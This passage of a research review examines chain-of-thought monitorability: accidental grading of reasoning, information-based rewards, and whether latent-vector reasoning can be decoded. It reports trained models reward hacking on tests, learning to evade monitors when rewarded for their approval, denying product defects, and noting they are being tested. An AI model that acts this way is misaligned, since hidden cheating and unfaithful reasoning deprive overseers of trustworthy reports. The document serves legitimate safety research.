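| MiniMax-M1 | Heavy training against a reward model that reads the reasoning | How the developer chose the initial examples |
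| Llama Nemotron | Imitation of long traces; format reward | Whether the preference reward model read it |
| Kimi K2 | Severe length penalty, leaving a paragraph at most | Whether the final reward model read it |

The post assumes, based on a guess about Chinese regulation, that Qwen3's preference training did score the reasoning. The MiniMax case is better documented. The reward model favoured long reasoning, and the model being trained learned to exploit this by writing more. The developers repeatedly had to catch the problem and recalibrate the reward model. A text scorer can therefore have an unintended bias that training will exploit.

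DeepSeek's harmlessness reward is the clearest example of a content reward in a widely used model. The disclosures don't show how much it changed what R1 writes. Measuring that change would require a version of R1 trained without the reward.

### Scoring the reasoning by accident

OpenAI aims to avoid strong optimisation pressure on its models' reasoning, but both OpenAI and Anthropic have found that their training systems applied some anyway.

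Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed the reasoning to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error in Opus 4.6 had affected under 0.01% of episodes, mostly near the end of training. Opus 4's reasoning was also exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to avoid this.

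Redwood Research argues that checking 100 random inputs to the reward function would probably have caught the larger error. If 8% of inputs contain reasoning, the chance of seeing at least one is about 99.98% (1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰). For the smaller error, the chance is at most 1%. An automated test could cover many more cases by changing only the reasoning in a recorded episode and checking whether the reward changes.

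The same article praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of the reward. OpenAI later disclosed that graders had read the reasoning in parts of its training, which it discovered with a system built to search for such cases. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines the company's evidence that this did little harm. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of episodes. Seeing the reasoning had no measurable effect on the grader's scores, and monitorability stayed fairly constant. OpenAI also repeated GPT-5.4 Instant's training without the error and found no difference in monitorability.

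Redwood Research accepts most of this, estimating that the evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. Its remaining doubt is about rare statements. Suppose a model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader penalised it only in those episodes. That would involve 1.5% × 0.1% of all episodes, or 15 in a million. Comparing average rewards or measuring general monitorability would probably not detect this, but a company's training run is so large that even this little pressure might teach the model to stop mentioning the goal. Redwood estimates perhaps a 3% chance that something like this happened.

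OpenAI also ran experiments that deliberately scored reasoning. In all but one, the scoring affected more samples than in any released model, without substantially changing the properties the researchers measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounds. This is good evidence about those properties, but a habit of mentioning bad intentions might be easier to train away.

Redwood thinks indirect pressure could matter more than these accidents. Anthropic's models sometimes think in the output, where training scores it, and they may not distinguish strongly between their reasoning and their output. If that is right, keeping the reasoning away from every grader is worthwhile but won't be enough to protect it.

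### Rewarding traces that predict the output

Instead of scoring how a trace looks, Anwar and colleagues reward it for being informative about what the model then does. For a prompt x, the model writes several traces, each followed by an output. The reward for trace z and its output o is

log π(o|z,x) − log[average of π(o|z′,x) over the sampled traces z′],

where π is the model's own probability. The average includes z itself. Suppose the model gives its output a probability of 0.8 after its own trace, and 0.2 on average across all the traces. The reward is ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. If every trace makes the output 80% likely, the reward is ln 1 = 0, because reading this particular trace doesn't help to predict what comes next.

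The average of this quantity estimates the mutual information between reasoning and output, which limits how much a monitor can gain from reading the reasoning. With 16 traces per prompt, the output's average probability across the traces can't be lower than a sixteenth of its probability after its own trace, so the reward can't exceed ln 16, or 2.77. Anwar and colleagues divide this reward by the length of the output, multiply it by a constant and cap the result. In their coding experiment, a 50-token program with a raw reward of 1.39 would get 20 × 1.39/50, or about 0.55, which the cap reduces to 0.5.

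They tested the reward on three tasks with a built-in way to cheat:

- In coding, the model saw two of three tests, and the task reward depended only on those two. Code that passed them but failed the third counted as cheating.
- In mathematics, the checker accepted the right answer or any negative number.
- In formalisation, the model translated theorems into Lean, a language that computers can check. The reward required only that the translation compile, so an empty statement could pass.

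A monitor model read the reasoning and judged whether the model being trained was trying to cheat. In some runs, the trained model also earned a reward when the monitor found no attempt to cheat. Anwar and colleagues then added either their information reward or a label-based reward, which the model received when the monitor's verdict was correct. The table gives final results for 7-billion-parameter Qwen models.

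| Reward | Code: cheating | Code: monitor right | Maths: cheating | Maths: monitor right | Lean: cheating | Lean: monitor right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 96% | 92% | 99% | 32% | 85% | 16% |
| Task and monitor's approval | 72% | 28% | 97% | 6% | 98% | 1% |
| Both, plus information | 12% | 89% | 1% | 94% | 26% | 51% |
| Both, plus labels | 5% | 94% | 1% | 94% | 6% | 81% |
| Task reward that can't be cheated | 7% | 92% | 3% | 90% | 7% | 79% |

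In the first row, nothing rewarded or penalised the text. The coding model's cheating was still easy to spot, but the monitor can have caught at most about a third of it in mathematics and at most a fifth in Lean. Estimated mutual information also fell during training in those two tasks. Reasoning can therefore become less informative without any pressure on it. A repeat with Gemma, a Google model, gave a similar result on Lean, where task reward alone raised cheating from 6% to 83% while the monitor's accuracy fell from 73% to 17%.

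Rewarding the monitor's approval made things worse in all three tasks. The coding model cheated less for about the first 400 steps, then returned to cheating once the monitor stopped detecting it.

Adding the information reward reduced cheating sharply, plausibly because an output that doesn't follow from its trace is about as predictable from the other traces as from its own, and so gets little reward. The high monitor accuracies in that row don't show that the monitor could catch the cheating that remained. Only 12% of programs cheated, so a monitor that cleared everything would be right 88% of the time, and in mathematics it would be right 99% of the time.

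The information reward nearly matched the label-based one on coding and mathematics, but it was clearly worse on Lean. Performance was also lower, with 71% of programs genuinely correct, compared with 79% for the label-based reward, and 19% of maths answers correct, compared with 26%. But anyone with reliable labels could instead stop rewarding cheating, as in the last row of the table, which works about as well. The case for the information reward is therefore strongest where nobody can tell which outputs are cheats.

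### Restoring reasoning after the damage

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar and colleagues use the same reward in a separate stage of training, with no task reward and no monitor. They change it to reward all traces in the most informative quarter for their prompt equally, so training concentrates on the others. They also add a term that limits how much the model can change the outputs that follow a given trace.

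The limit is meant to make private codes expensive. It uses the χ² divergence,

Σ p²/q − 1,

where q is an output's original probability after a trace and p is its new one. Suppose a trace originally led to answer A 90% of the time and B 10%. Reversing these probabilities gives 0.1²/0.9 + 0.9²/0.1 − 1, or about 7.1, while a shift to 80% and 20% gives only 0.11. The experiments mostly allowed a divergence of between 0.4 and 1. A model can therefore learn to write different traces much more cheaply than it can give old ones new meanings.

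After compression, this training recovered 56% of the lost score on science questions while keeping 80% of the token savings. On competition mathematics, it recovered 24% of the lost score and kept 73% of the savings. Training that focused on the least informative traces did better than training on the average. The reasoning grew longer again, so there is still a trade-off between readability and token savings.

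A harder test began with a coding model that had already learned to cheat with almost no detection by the monitor. The further training reduced cheating from 86% to 27% and raised the share of correct programs from 11% to 49%. The monitor's detection rate for the remaining cheats rose from 1.4% to 37%, so it still missed most of them, and it raised false alarms on about 4% of other programs. Without the χ² limit, the monitor caught 55% of cheats but raised false alarms on 20% of other programs.

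The customer-support model improved more. Before the training, it denied known product defects in 56% of the relevant conversations, and the monitor caught 40% of those denials. Afterwards it denied them in 25%, and the monitor caught 93%.

These numbers combine two effects that Anwar and colleagues call revelation and replacement. In revelation, the model behaves as before but its reasoning exposes what it is doing. In replacement, the model reasons differently and therefore behaves differently. Most of the coding improvement came from replacement. An overseer might welcome both effects, but replacement makes this training harder to use for diagnosis. A developer who wants to know whether a model has a hidden tendency to deceive can lose the evidence if the training changes that tendency.

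In the earlier version of their work, Anwar and colleagues measured how often Qwen3-32B's reasoning traces mentioned that it was being tested. The share rose from 12% before training to 28% after training with the strongest limit on how much the model could change, but fell to 7% with the weakest limit. Compliance with harmful requests fell from 34% to between 5% and 12%. The researchers could not determine whether the training had exposed thoughts the model already had or given it new ones.

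### Does a reward for readability just buy plausible text?

Any reward for readable reasoning depends on a test, and a model can learn to pass the test without becoming more honest about its reasons. The runs that rewarded a monitor's approval are direct evidence of this, as is the sneaky prover, whose wrong solutions became more convincing to people.

One response is to remove the judge from training. The information reward doesn't depend on a monitor's judgement, so it doesn't train the model to satisfy a particular reader. But it is calculated from the model's own probabilities, so a trace that only the model can interpret could receive as high a reward as one in plain English. This happened in one of the five runs with the information reward in an arithmetic experiment that also rewarded the model for misleading a monitor. That run had the highest estimated mutual information of any run,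 but the monitor could not follow the reasoning, and the model became much worse at the task. Anwar and colleagues suggest calculating the probabilities with a different model, which would have to be able to interpret the trace, but they did not test this.

A model could also inflate the reward by copying its answer into the reasoning. On Lean, the whole final statement appeared in 53% of traces after training with the information reward, and in none after training with a reward that couldn't be cheated. Anwar and colleagues think the copies were mostly drafts, since the model often wrote a candidate statement partway through and sometimes corrected it. Removing all copied passages changed the monitor's accuracy by less than two points on every task.

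Anwar and colleagues also told GPT-OSS-120B how its reasoning would be scored. When the prompt said that the evaluator rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable, the share of traces with repeated copies of the answer rose from 4% to 55%. A judge found an explicit attempt to exploit the scoring in only about 1% of traces, and the estimated mutual information rose modestly, from 0.051 to 0.064. They conclude that current models don't generally game the reward. The increase in copying suggests that whether a model does so depends partly on how much it knows about its training.

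Another reply is to test whether the written reasoning affects the answer. Anwar and colleagues stopped traces at successive points, let the model continue from each, and looked for passages that changed the probability of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. For the compressed model, the share of traces with such a passage rose from 37% to 42% after the information training. On a set of ethical questions with a cue towards one answer, it rose from 24% to 32%. Most traces still had no such passage. The uncertainty ranges also overlap widely, so the increases are only weak evidence that the reasoning had come to affect the answer.

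Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, object to the information reward for a different reason: it can favour details irrelevant to what the monitor is looking for, such as the sorting algorithm in the earlier example. They instead train on prompts with a known addition, such as a suggested answer, a medical finding or an incentive to deceive. In one of their three methods, a copy of the model receives extra instructions to explain how it used or rejected the addition, and the model learns to imitate these explanations without seeing the instructions. The second method uses rewards from separate judges of the reasoning and the answer, and the third uses feedback from an instructed copy on the model's own traces.

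This directly trains a model to report the information an overseer wants, but it could also teach the model to mention anything conspicuous in the prompt, whether or not it affected the answer. The training examples therefore include cases where the addition made no difference, and the evaluation penalises false alarms. All three methods generally improved scores on twelve tests.

Even these scores can't establish that a monitor detects real influence. In the earlier example, the hint caused at least 60 of every 85 hinted answers, and a monitor that flagged 60 of them got full marks. That assumes every flag fell on an answer the hint had caused. Fu and colleagues calculate the least favourable possibility as well. If T is the share of hinted answers flagged and R is the minimum share caused by the hint, the monitor may have caught as little as

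(T + R − 1)/R

of the answers the hint caused. With T and R both at 60/85, that is 58%. The difference can reverse a conclusion about training. On logic problems with suggested answers, one of the methods raised a small Qwen model's score by 12 points on the favourable assumption and lowered it by 6 on the unfavourable one.

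## Can reasoning in vectors stay readable?

All the rewards on reasoning described so far can score only text. A model that reasons in vectors writes nothing until it answers, so people can follow its reasoning only by translating the vectors. People can often do this for small models solving school maths problems, probably because researchers trained those vectors to stand in for written steps.

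### Feeding a vector back

A language model normally converts each token it writes back into a vector before the next forward pass. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut, a method in which the model skips choosing tokens between two special markers and uses the last layer's vector directly as its next input. After a fixed number of these steps, the model returns to writing words.

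Suppose Ann buys 5 packs of 4 pencils and loses 6 of the pencils. A model that reasons in writing produces "5 × 4 = 20", then "20 − 6 = 14", and answers 14. A version that compresses each written step into a vector produces two vectors and then answers 14. If the model still solves the problem in two steps, the first vector must encode the 20, or something equivalent, for the second step to use.

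A vector can carry much more information than a token. GPT-2, the small model used in most of these experiments, chooses among 50,257 tokens, so each token conveys at most log₂ 50,257, or about 15.6 bits. Its vectors contain 768 numbers. Even if later layers could distinguish only two levels of each number, a vector could convey up to 768 bits. A vector can also represent more than one possible answer. If a model gives some weight to both multiplying 5 and 4 and adding them, it must still write either 20 or 9, but a vector can keep some of both. *Ulterior Motives* (2026) attributes both the efficiency of models that reason in vectors and the safety concern about them to the vectors having no inherent meaning as text.

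### Three training signals

Coconut replaces written steps in stages. The model first learns to write both steps of the pencil problem. In the next stage, a vector replaces "5 × 4 = 20" and the model still writes "20 − 6 = 14". In the last stage, it writes only the answer. At each stage, training minimises

−Σ log p(yₜ | question, vectors, earlier words),

summed over the words yₜ that remain. Nothing scores the first vector directly. It lowers the loss only if it helps the model predict "20 − 6 = 14", and Hao and colleagues stress that this doesn't require it to be a compressed copy of the missing step.

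Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, trained one model on two routes to the answer at the same time. One route goes through written steps and the other through six vectors. Both end with "The answer is:", and training pulls the model's activations at the colon together:

α · L_written + β · L_vector + γ · (1/M) Σ |h_written − h_vector|.

The first two terms are ordinary text losses, one for each route. The third compares the activations h at the colon in each of the model's M layers, and it adjusts only the vector route. The written route leaves out the last step, "20 − 6 = 14", so that the model can't copy the answer from it. Without the third term, GPT-2's accuracy on school maths fell from 43.7% to 24.5%.

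Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SIM-CoT*, added labels for every step. During training, a second language model, the decoder, receives a single vector vₖ and has to write out step k. The loss is

−λ₁ Σ log p_decoder(step k | vₖ) − λ₂ log p(answer | question, all vectors).

For the pencil problem, the decoder receives only the first vector and must produce "5 × 4 = 20". Training uses its errors to adjust both the vector and the decoder. The finished model doesn't need the decoder to answer questions, but people can keep it to translate the vectors into text.

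The table compares accuracy on the same school maths test, with each study's own written-reasoning model as the baseline.

| Method and model | Accuracy with vectors | Accuracy with written steps | Tokens or vectors | Tokens when written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 34.1% | 42.9% | 8.2 | 25.0 |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 43.7% | 44.1% | 8 | 25.1 |
| CODI, Llama 1B | 55.6% | 61.6% | 8 | 25.4 |
| SIM-CoT on Coconut, GPT-2 | 44.8% | 42.7% | 12.2 | 27.6 |
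| SIM-CoT on CODI, Llama 1B | 56.1% | 58.4% | 13.2 | 25.3 |
| SIM-CoT on CODI, Llama 8B | 64.1% | 71.7% | 7.2 | 27.4 |

The studies count tokens slightly differently, since CODI's figure leaves out the answer. The reduction in tokens is also small in absolute terms because the written steps were bare equations. Shen and colleagues also trained on steps in full sentences, which averaged 62 tokens for GPT-2. CODI still used six vectors and two markers, and it scored 35.3%, compared with 34.8% for written reasoning. Vectors matched or beat written reasoning only in GPT-2, and in the largest model they scored 7.6 points lower.

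### What people could decode

The usual way to read these vectors is to apply the step the model skipped, converting each vector into the words it makes most likely. This method suits them better than an adapter's output because they come from the last layer, which pretraining shaped to predict words.

*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) gives an example from Coconut on GPT-2. The model has to find the total time Carmen takes to solve 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The first vector's most likely words included 3 and 10, and the second's top word was 30. The fourth vector's most likely words included 5 and 8, and the fifth's top word was 40. After the sixth vector, the top word was 70, the correct answer.

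To see how common this is, Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched each vector's ten most likely words for a complete correct solution, with every number appearing before the result that depends on it. Among problems that Coconut on GPT-2 answered correctly, they found one in 65%, or 93% if the search could also take numbers from the question. For CODI, and for Coconut on Llama 1B, the share was 65–71% with numbers from the question and only 8–17% without them. Those vectors mostly held results, and a reader had to work out where the results came from. When the researchers searched for solutions to other problems instead, they found them only 2–8% of the time, even with five tries, so the search wasn't just finding chance matches.

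Shen and colleagues report similar success with CODI. On correctly answered problems, the top five words decoded from its vectors included the expected intermediate results 97% of the time when there was one step and 75% when there were three. But the decoded words may leave out some of what the vectors contain. A GPT-2 trained to write only the kind of intermediate results that people decode from CODI scored 34.0%, almost ten points below CODI. Part of that gap could come from CODI's extra training in writing full solutions.

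These checks need a known solution, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe also tried guessing each step from the decoded numbers and testing the guess by changing the question. If a vector encodes 5 × 4 = 20, changing 5 packs to 7 in the question should turn the decoded 20 into 28. For Coconut on GPT-2, they found a full chain of steps for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass at least one of three such tests, and for 67% when each step had to pass all three. The share was up to 62 percentage points lower for wrong answers, whose reasoning an overseer would most want to read.

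### Are the decoded steps the ones the model uses?

A vector can contain the number 20 without affecting the answer, since the model can also look back at the question. The simplest way to check whether the vectors affect the answer is to remove them. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) did this in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, using GPT-2 models trained on school maths and on logic puzzles with invented words, such as "Every zumpus is a jompus". They also trained a control model through the same stages as Coconut, but replaced the vectors with fixed pause tokens, so it had no result to feed back.

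| Model | Puzzles | Puzzles, thoughts removed | Maths | Maths, thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Pause tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

The models didn't need the vectors to solve the puzzles. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found the same thing, which limits how far any decoding of those vectors can be trusted to explain the answer. Removing the vectors made the models much worse at maths, but this could be partly because they had never been trained to answer without them.

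Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained other models to answer in three ways: directly, after written steps or after vectors. On the puzzles, vectors and direct answers scored within half a point of each other. On maths, Coconut's vectors scored within a point of direct answers, while CODI's vectors raised GPT-2's score by 5.9 points and lowered Llama 1B's by 2.4. Written steps scored higher than vectors on maths in every case, by 3.5 to 29.3 points. So even where a model depends on its vectors, the same model trained to answer directly might have done almost as well.

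Removing vectors can also mislead in the opposite direction, by making them seem to hold more about a problem than they do. *CALR* (2026) examined RoT, a system that compresses reasoning by way of rendered text. RoT's accuracy fell from 43% to 1% when the researchers removed or randomised its vectors, but was still 42% when they substituted vectors from a different problem. The model needed vectors of the right kind in those positions, but they didn't have to come from the problem it was solving. Decoding the vectors recovered no reasoning.

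A swap is therefore more informative than a deletion. If Ann's first vector really carries the 20, replacing it with one that carries 28 should change the answer from 14 to 22. Aswal and colleagues ran a related test. They gave the model a different problem, restored some activations from the original one, and measured how far its output moved back:

1 − D_restored / D_changed,

where each D is the KL divergence from the original output. If switching problems produces a divergence of 2.0 and restoring the vectors reduces it to 0.5, the score is 0.75. On the puzzles, restoring the vectors had no effect. On maths, restoring all of them together had the strongest effect of anything tried in Coconut and CODI, although single vectors had only small effects. This is good evidence that the content of the vectors influences answers to maths problems.

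Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues found in *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?* that, on three-step problems, their model stored the two intermediate values in the third and fifth of its six vectors. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) also combined decoding with interventions, and Aswal and colleagues cite it as evidence that early vectors can steer what follows.

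But the decoded numbers alone would not have been conclusive. In Aswal and colleagues' experiments, the pause-token model produced more matches with the expected intermediate results than CODI did, despite scoring 15 points lower on maths. Evidently, something else in the training or in the method used to read the vectors can make the right numbers appear.

### Do the vectors hold several paths at once?

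Hao and colleagues suggested that Coconut solves the puzzles by exploring several paths in parallel. They stopped the model after one or two vectors, made it continue in words, and recorded the probability of each possible next step. In one puzzle, the most probable option was "lempus" after one vector, at 0.33, but after two vectors it was "rorpus", on a different branch, at 0.87. A model that had already committed to "lempus" in writing would have had to backtrack to make that switch.

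Removing the vectors didn't hurt performance, as it should have if the model solved the puzzles this way. There was already a hint of this in Hao and colleagues' results, where a version with pause tokens scored 96.6%, close to Coconut's 97.0%. Aswal and colleagues later found the same search-like pattern in their pause-token model. They also point out that most of the probability went to options that led to the right answer, whereas a real search would also keep wrong options open.

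Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, looked for parallel reasoning paths in maths, where the vectors do matter. They sampled 100 continuations after one step in vectors and found an average of 19 different next steps, compared with fewer than 4 after one written step. After five steps, the figures were 16 for vectors and 1.3 for written steps. A search that kept every path open would have accumulated more options over time, so they conclude that the model prunes paths.

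The extra variety did not make the majority vote more accurate. After one step in vectors, at least one of the 100 continuations was correct for 82% of problems, compared with 62% after a written step, but the majority answer was correct for 44% in both cases. By the fifth step, the majority vote was four percentage points less accurate with vectors. The variety could mean that a vector holds several candidate solutions, but a vector that was vague about the first step would also produce scattered continuations.

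Parallel reasoning paths, even if real, would make the vectors harder for an overseer to summarise. A list of likely words can show that 20 and 9 are both present, but not which of them the model will use in later steps.

### Do the findings extend to larger models?

The post *latent reasoning models might be a good thing* argues that vectors could become easier to interpret than text in very large models, because each vector compresses a whole thought and written reasoning probably won't stay faithful. Six vectors are fewer things to study than thousands of tokens, but the argument depends on a larger model keeping one recognisable thought in each vector, and the limited evidence on the effect of model size is mixed.

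When Dilgren and Wiegreffe moved from GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to Llama 1B, the share of problems with a verified chain of steps changed by at most 8 points for CODI but fell by up to 49 points for Coconut. A likely reason is that the larger model relied less on Coconut's vectors. It scored 35.7% on maths, compared with 30.1% for a Llama trained to answer immediately. The vectors may have become harder to read mainly because they held less of the reasoning, rather than because they encoded it differently.

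Wei and colleagues trained models of up to 8 billion parameters, but their evidence about readability consists of selected examples. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) extended causal tests of Coconut and CODI to a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. All of these models are small by current standards, and most of the problems take two to four steps. A long programming task might need thousands of vectors, with intermediate results that no single word could name. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also warn that reading vectors as words may fail for models that learn latent reasoning during pretraining, because those models would have a weaker bias toward human language.

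### Testing the case for step labels

The best argument for SIM-CoT's step labels is that Coconut's training sometimes collapsed without them. This happened when Wei and colleagues increased the number of reasoning steps that Coconut carried in vectors to five. Accuracy fell to 12.5%, and the average distance between a problem's vectors dropped from 28.3 to 4.2, making them nearly identical. The vectors decoded mostly to numbers, and the plus and minus signs were gone. With step labels, the distance was 32.8 and training remained stable.

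In one example, the decoder translated a problem about 120 watermelons into 0.3 × 120 = 36, 120 − 36 = 84, ¾ × 84 = 63 and 84 − 63 = 21. This is much easier to follow than a list of likely words. But Wei and colleagues don't report how often such translations are right, and the decoder, like a powerful probe, might compute 36 from a vector that held only 0.3 and 120. CODI's vectors were also often decodable without a label for each one.

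The labels also don't force the main model to use the labelled information, much as a concept bottleneck can pass unlabelled information alongside its concepts. Cui and colleagues tested whether models rely on this information by adding strong random noise after the vector reasoning. Their tests included CoLaR, which trains each vector to match the average of several consecutive word vectors.

| Method | Label for each vector | Maths, GPT-2 | Maths, Llama 1B | Puzzles, Llama 1B |
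|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | None | 34.1% → 3.8% | 37.0% → 20.6% | 99.4% → 99.4% |
| CODI | None | 43.6% → 8.9% | 55.6% → 27.5% | 100% → 99.6% |
| SIM-CoT | Written step | 42.2% → 7.1% | 56.0% → 10.1% | 100% → 97.6% |
| CoLaR | Average of word vectors | 18.4% → 2.8% | 25.2% → 3.3% | 98.2% → 60.9% |

Cui and colleagues conclude that stronger supervision reduces shortcuts. The maths results for Llama support this, but those for GPT-2 show no clear difference. On the puzzles, SIM-CoT bypassed its vectors almost as completely as Coconut did. CoLaR relied on its vectors most consistently but was much less accurate at maths.

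Adding noise is a crude test. The noise was about a hundred times as large as the vectors. When Cui and colleagues added it to written reasoning on the puzzles, accuracy fell to 0.4%. Guessing between the two options would have given about 50%, so the noise must have stopped the model from producing a sensible answer. As with RoT, a large fall in accuracy doesn't prove that the model was using the specific content of the reasoning.

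Cui and colleagues also suggest that stronger supervision limits a model's ability to keep several possible solutions open. CoLaR on GPT-2 did produce the fewest different answers, an average of 3.2 in 100 samples. But SIM-CoT produced slightly more than CODI in both models, so labeling individual steps doesn't necessarily make answers less varied.

Step labels therefore seem to help vectors stay distinct and translatable, and they sometimes make a model rely more on those vectors. Nobody has yet shown that step labels make the vectors a complete account of the model's reasoning.

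### What happens when the labels run out?

SIM-CoT needs written steps to imitate. Researchers had produced its training set of about 385,000 maths problems with GPT-4's help, and each solution was already divided into short equations. For a hard research problem, there may be no written solution to copy. A developer could have a text-based model write the reasoning first and then compress it, but the vectors would also lack whatever that text left out. And a decoder trained only to write equations might translate a plan to cheat into a plausible equation.

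So far, training on written steps has also been necessary for good performance. When Hao and colleagues trained Coconut on questions and answers alone, it scored 14.4% on maths, below the 16.5% of a model with no reasoning. This gives developers a reason to keep using human text, but only until someone finds another way to train the vectors.

Outcome rewards are the obvious candidate for training models that reason in vectors, but they are hard to apply. The usual algorithms make the tokens in successful outputs more probable, and a vector that the model feeds back into itself has no probability to adjust. *SLPO* (2026) describes this kind of training as unexplored before its own method, which uses a substitute policy. *Latent Thought Credit* (2026) samples a latent thought, holds it fixed and generates several answers from it. If 6 of 8 answers are correct, the thought's estimated value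 is 0.75, and training favours it over thoughts with lower values.

Suppose a developer trains a model with SIM-CoT, removes the step labels and continues with rewards for correct answers. The new objective would not require the model to keep encoding 20 the way the decoder learned. The encoding could drift without lowering the reward, as it can in written reasoning, but a penalty on unlikely words could not be applied to reasoning in vectors. The old decoder might still produce fluent equations that no longer matched the computation.

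No study appears to have tested this. Wei and colleagues leave the combination with reinforcement learning to future work. The closest experiment is *The Weight of Silence* (2026), which compared a chess model before and after outcome-reward training. The model didn't rely on the specific content of its latent thoughts at either point, so the experiment can't show whether useful content would have stayed readable. *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026), a paper on looped models, reports that standard reward training has done little to improve latent reasoners, so developers may not have had much reason to run the test.

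Indirect evidence suggests that readability would be hard to keep. *LanteRn* (2026) trains a model that reasons about pictures partly in vectors, rewarding it for correct answers and format. The stated hope is that these rewards will move the vectors away from visual appearance and towards whatever is useful for the task. If they did, comparing the vectors with images would presumably reveal less.

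Coconut also loses some of its connection with written steps when training no longer includes them, even without any reward. When Cui and colleagues stopped the finished model after fewer vectors than usual, it often gave the answer straight away, although earlier stages had taught it to write out the remaining steps. Mixing examples from those stages back into training restored the written steps and raised GPT-2's maths accuracy from 34.1% to 41.1%.

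However, continued practice with text may not make the vectors matter more. Aswal and colleagues trained a similar mixed version of Coconut, which scored 30.8% on maths with its vectors and 39.1% without them. This may be because, without vectors, the model went back to writing out its steps, as it had learned to do in the earliest stage of training.

To test this directly, researchers could save copies of a SIM-CoT model throughout reward training and decode each copy's reasoning vectors with both the original decoder and a newly trained one. If only the new decoder succeeded, the vectors would still contain the information but encode it differently. If both failed, the result would be ambiguous, as with any failed probe. Researchers could then swap vectors between problems to check whether the model still used the information the decoders could read.

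## What makes a model depend less on its written reasoning?

A model that reasons in text has to write down only what its layers can't finish within one forward pass. If the layers can do more per pass, the text can contain less of the reasoning while still being in plain English.

Suppose a problem takes twelve steps, each depending on the one before. A model that can do two steps per pass has to write at least five intermediate results before the answer. A model that can do four has to write two, and one that can do all twelve can answer immediately. Like the program that wrote down only every second Catalan number, the stronger models write results that still mean what they appear to mean, but they write fewer of them, so the text covers less of the computation. A model may write more results than it needs to, but only habit keeps the extra ones visible.

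A model's no-CoT capability is what it can do without writing any reasoning. Researchers often express it as a time horizon, which is roughly how long people need for problems that the model solves half the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports measurements by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) on competition mathematics. Astra's horizon was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI cautioned that Astra's figure may be too high because its training data may have included test problems.

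### Larger models and the monitorability tax

A larger model does more computation per token, so more of its reasoning can happen inside its activations. But a very small model may be bad at using written reasoning, which could also make it hard to monitor.

In December 2025, OpenAI tested this with a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about a hundred. The larger models had more layers and wider vectors. OpenAI then trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. The researchers ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort, which affect how much it writes, and compared the monitorability of models that scored equally on standard capability tests.

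One study found that a small model writing a lot could roughly match a large model writing little, and was easier to monitor. The drawback is a "monitorability tax", which the study uses to mean both the extra computation and a small loss of capability. Suppose each token takes 10 units of computation in the large model and 1 unit in the small one. The large model writes 1,000 tokens, using 10,000 units, and the small model needs 20,000 tokens, or 20,000 units, to get a similar score. With 20,000 units, the large model could have written 2,000 tokens and perhaps scored a little higher. A developer who chooses the small model gives up that difference to get reasoning that is easier to monitor.

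OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one was noticeably out of line with the rest, so chance differences between training runs may have affected the results. The capability tests resembled the training tasks, so the tax might be higher on unfamiliar work. The comparison also ignores waiting time, which matters to a customer if the small model has to write twenty times as much.

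OpenAI's results suggest that, at equal capability, a model that writes less reasoning tends to be harder to monitor. But shorter reasoning doesn't necessarily mean more hidden thought, because a stronger model may make fewer mistakes and backtrack less. In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, Raschka points out that the small GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more tokens than Sol at similar performance, and doubts that anyone considers Sol much less interpretable for that reason.

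### Better prediction of text

Pretraining can improve a model's ability to solve problems without a chain of thought, even if nobody intends it to. People often write down a result without showing their work. If a document contains "17 × 24 = 408", a model can only give "408" a high probability by computing or remembering the product without writing out the steps. Each skipped step in human writing therefore puts some pressure on the model to do that step internally.

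draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence that this matters in practice. The post compares the perplexity of base models, meaning models that have only gone through pretraining, with what the finished models can do without reasoning. Lower perplexity, which means better prediction of text, went with higher no-CoT capability, and the correlation was strong.

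The correlation doesn't show that better prediction is the cause. Newer models usually also have more parameters and better data, and either could lower perplexity and raise no-CoT capability. The distinction may not matter much to a developer, because the usual ways of improving a base model all lower its perplexity. If they also raise no-CoT capability, written reasoning becomes less necessary with each generation, even if nobody penalises it.

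In November 2026, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* They studied the effects of pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on data generated by other models. As stand-ins for monitorability, they measured no-CoT capability and CoT controllability, which is a model's ability to shape its reasoning text on instruction.

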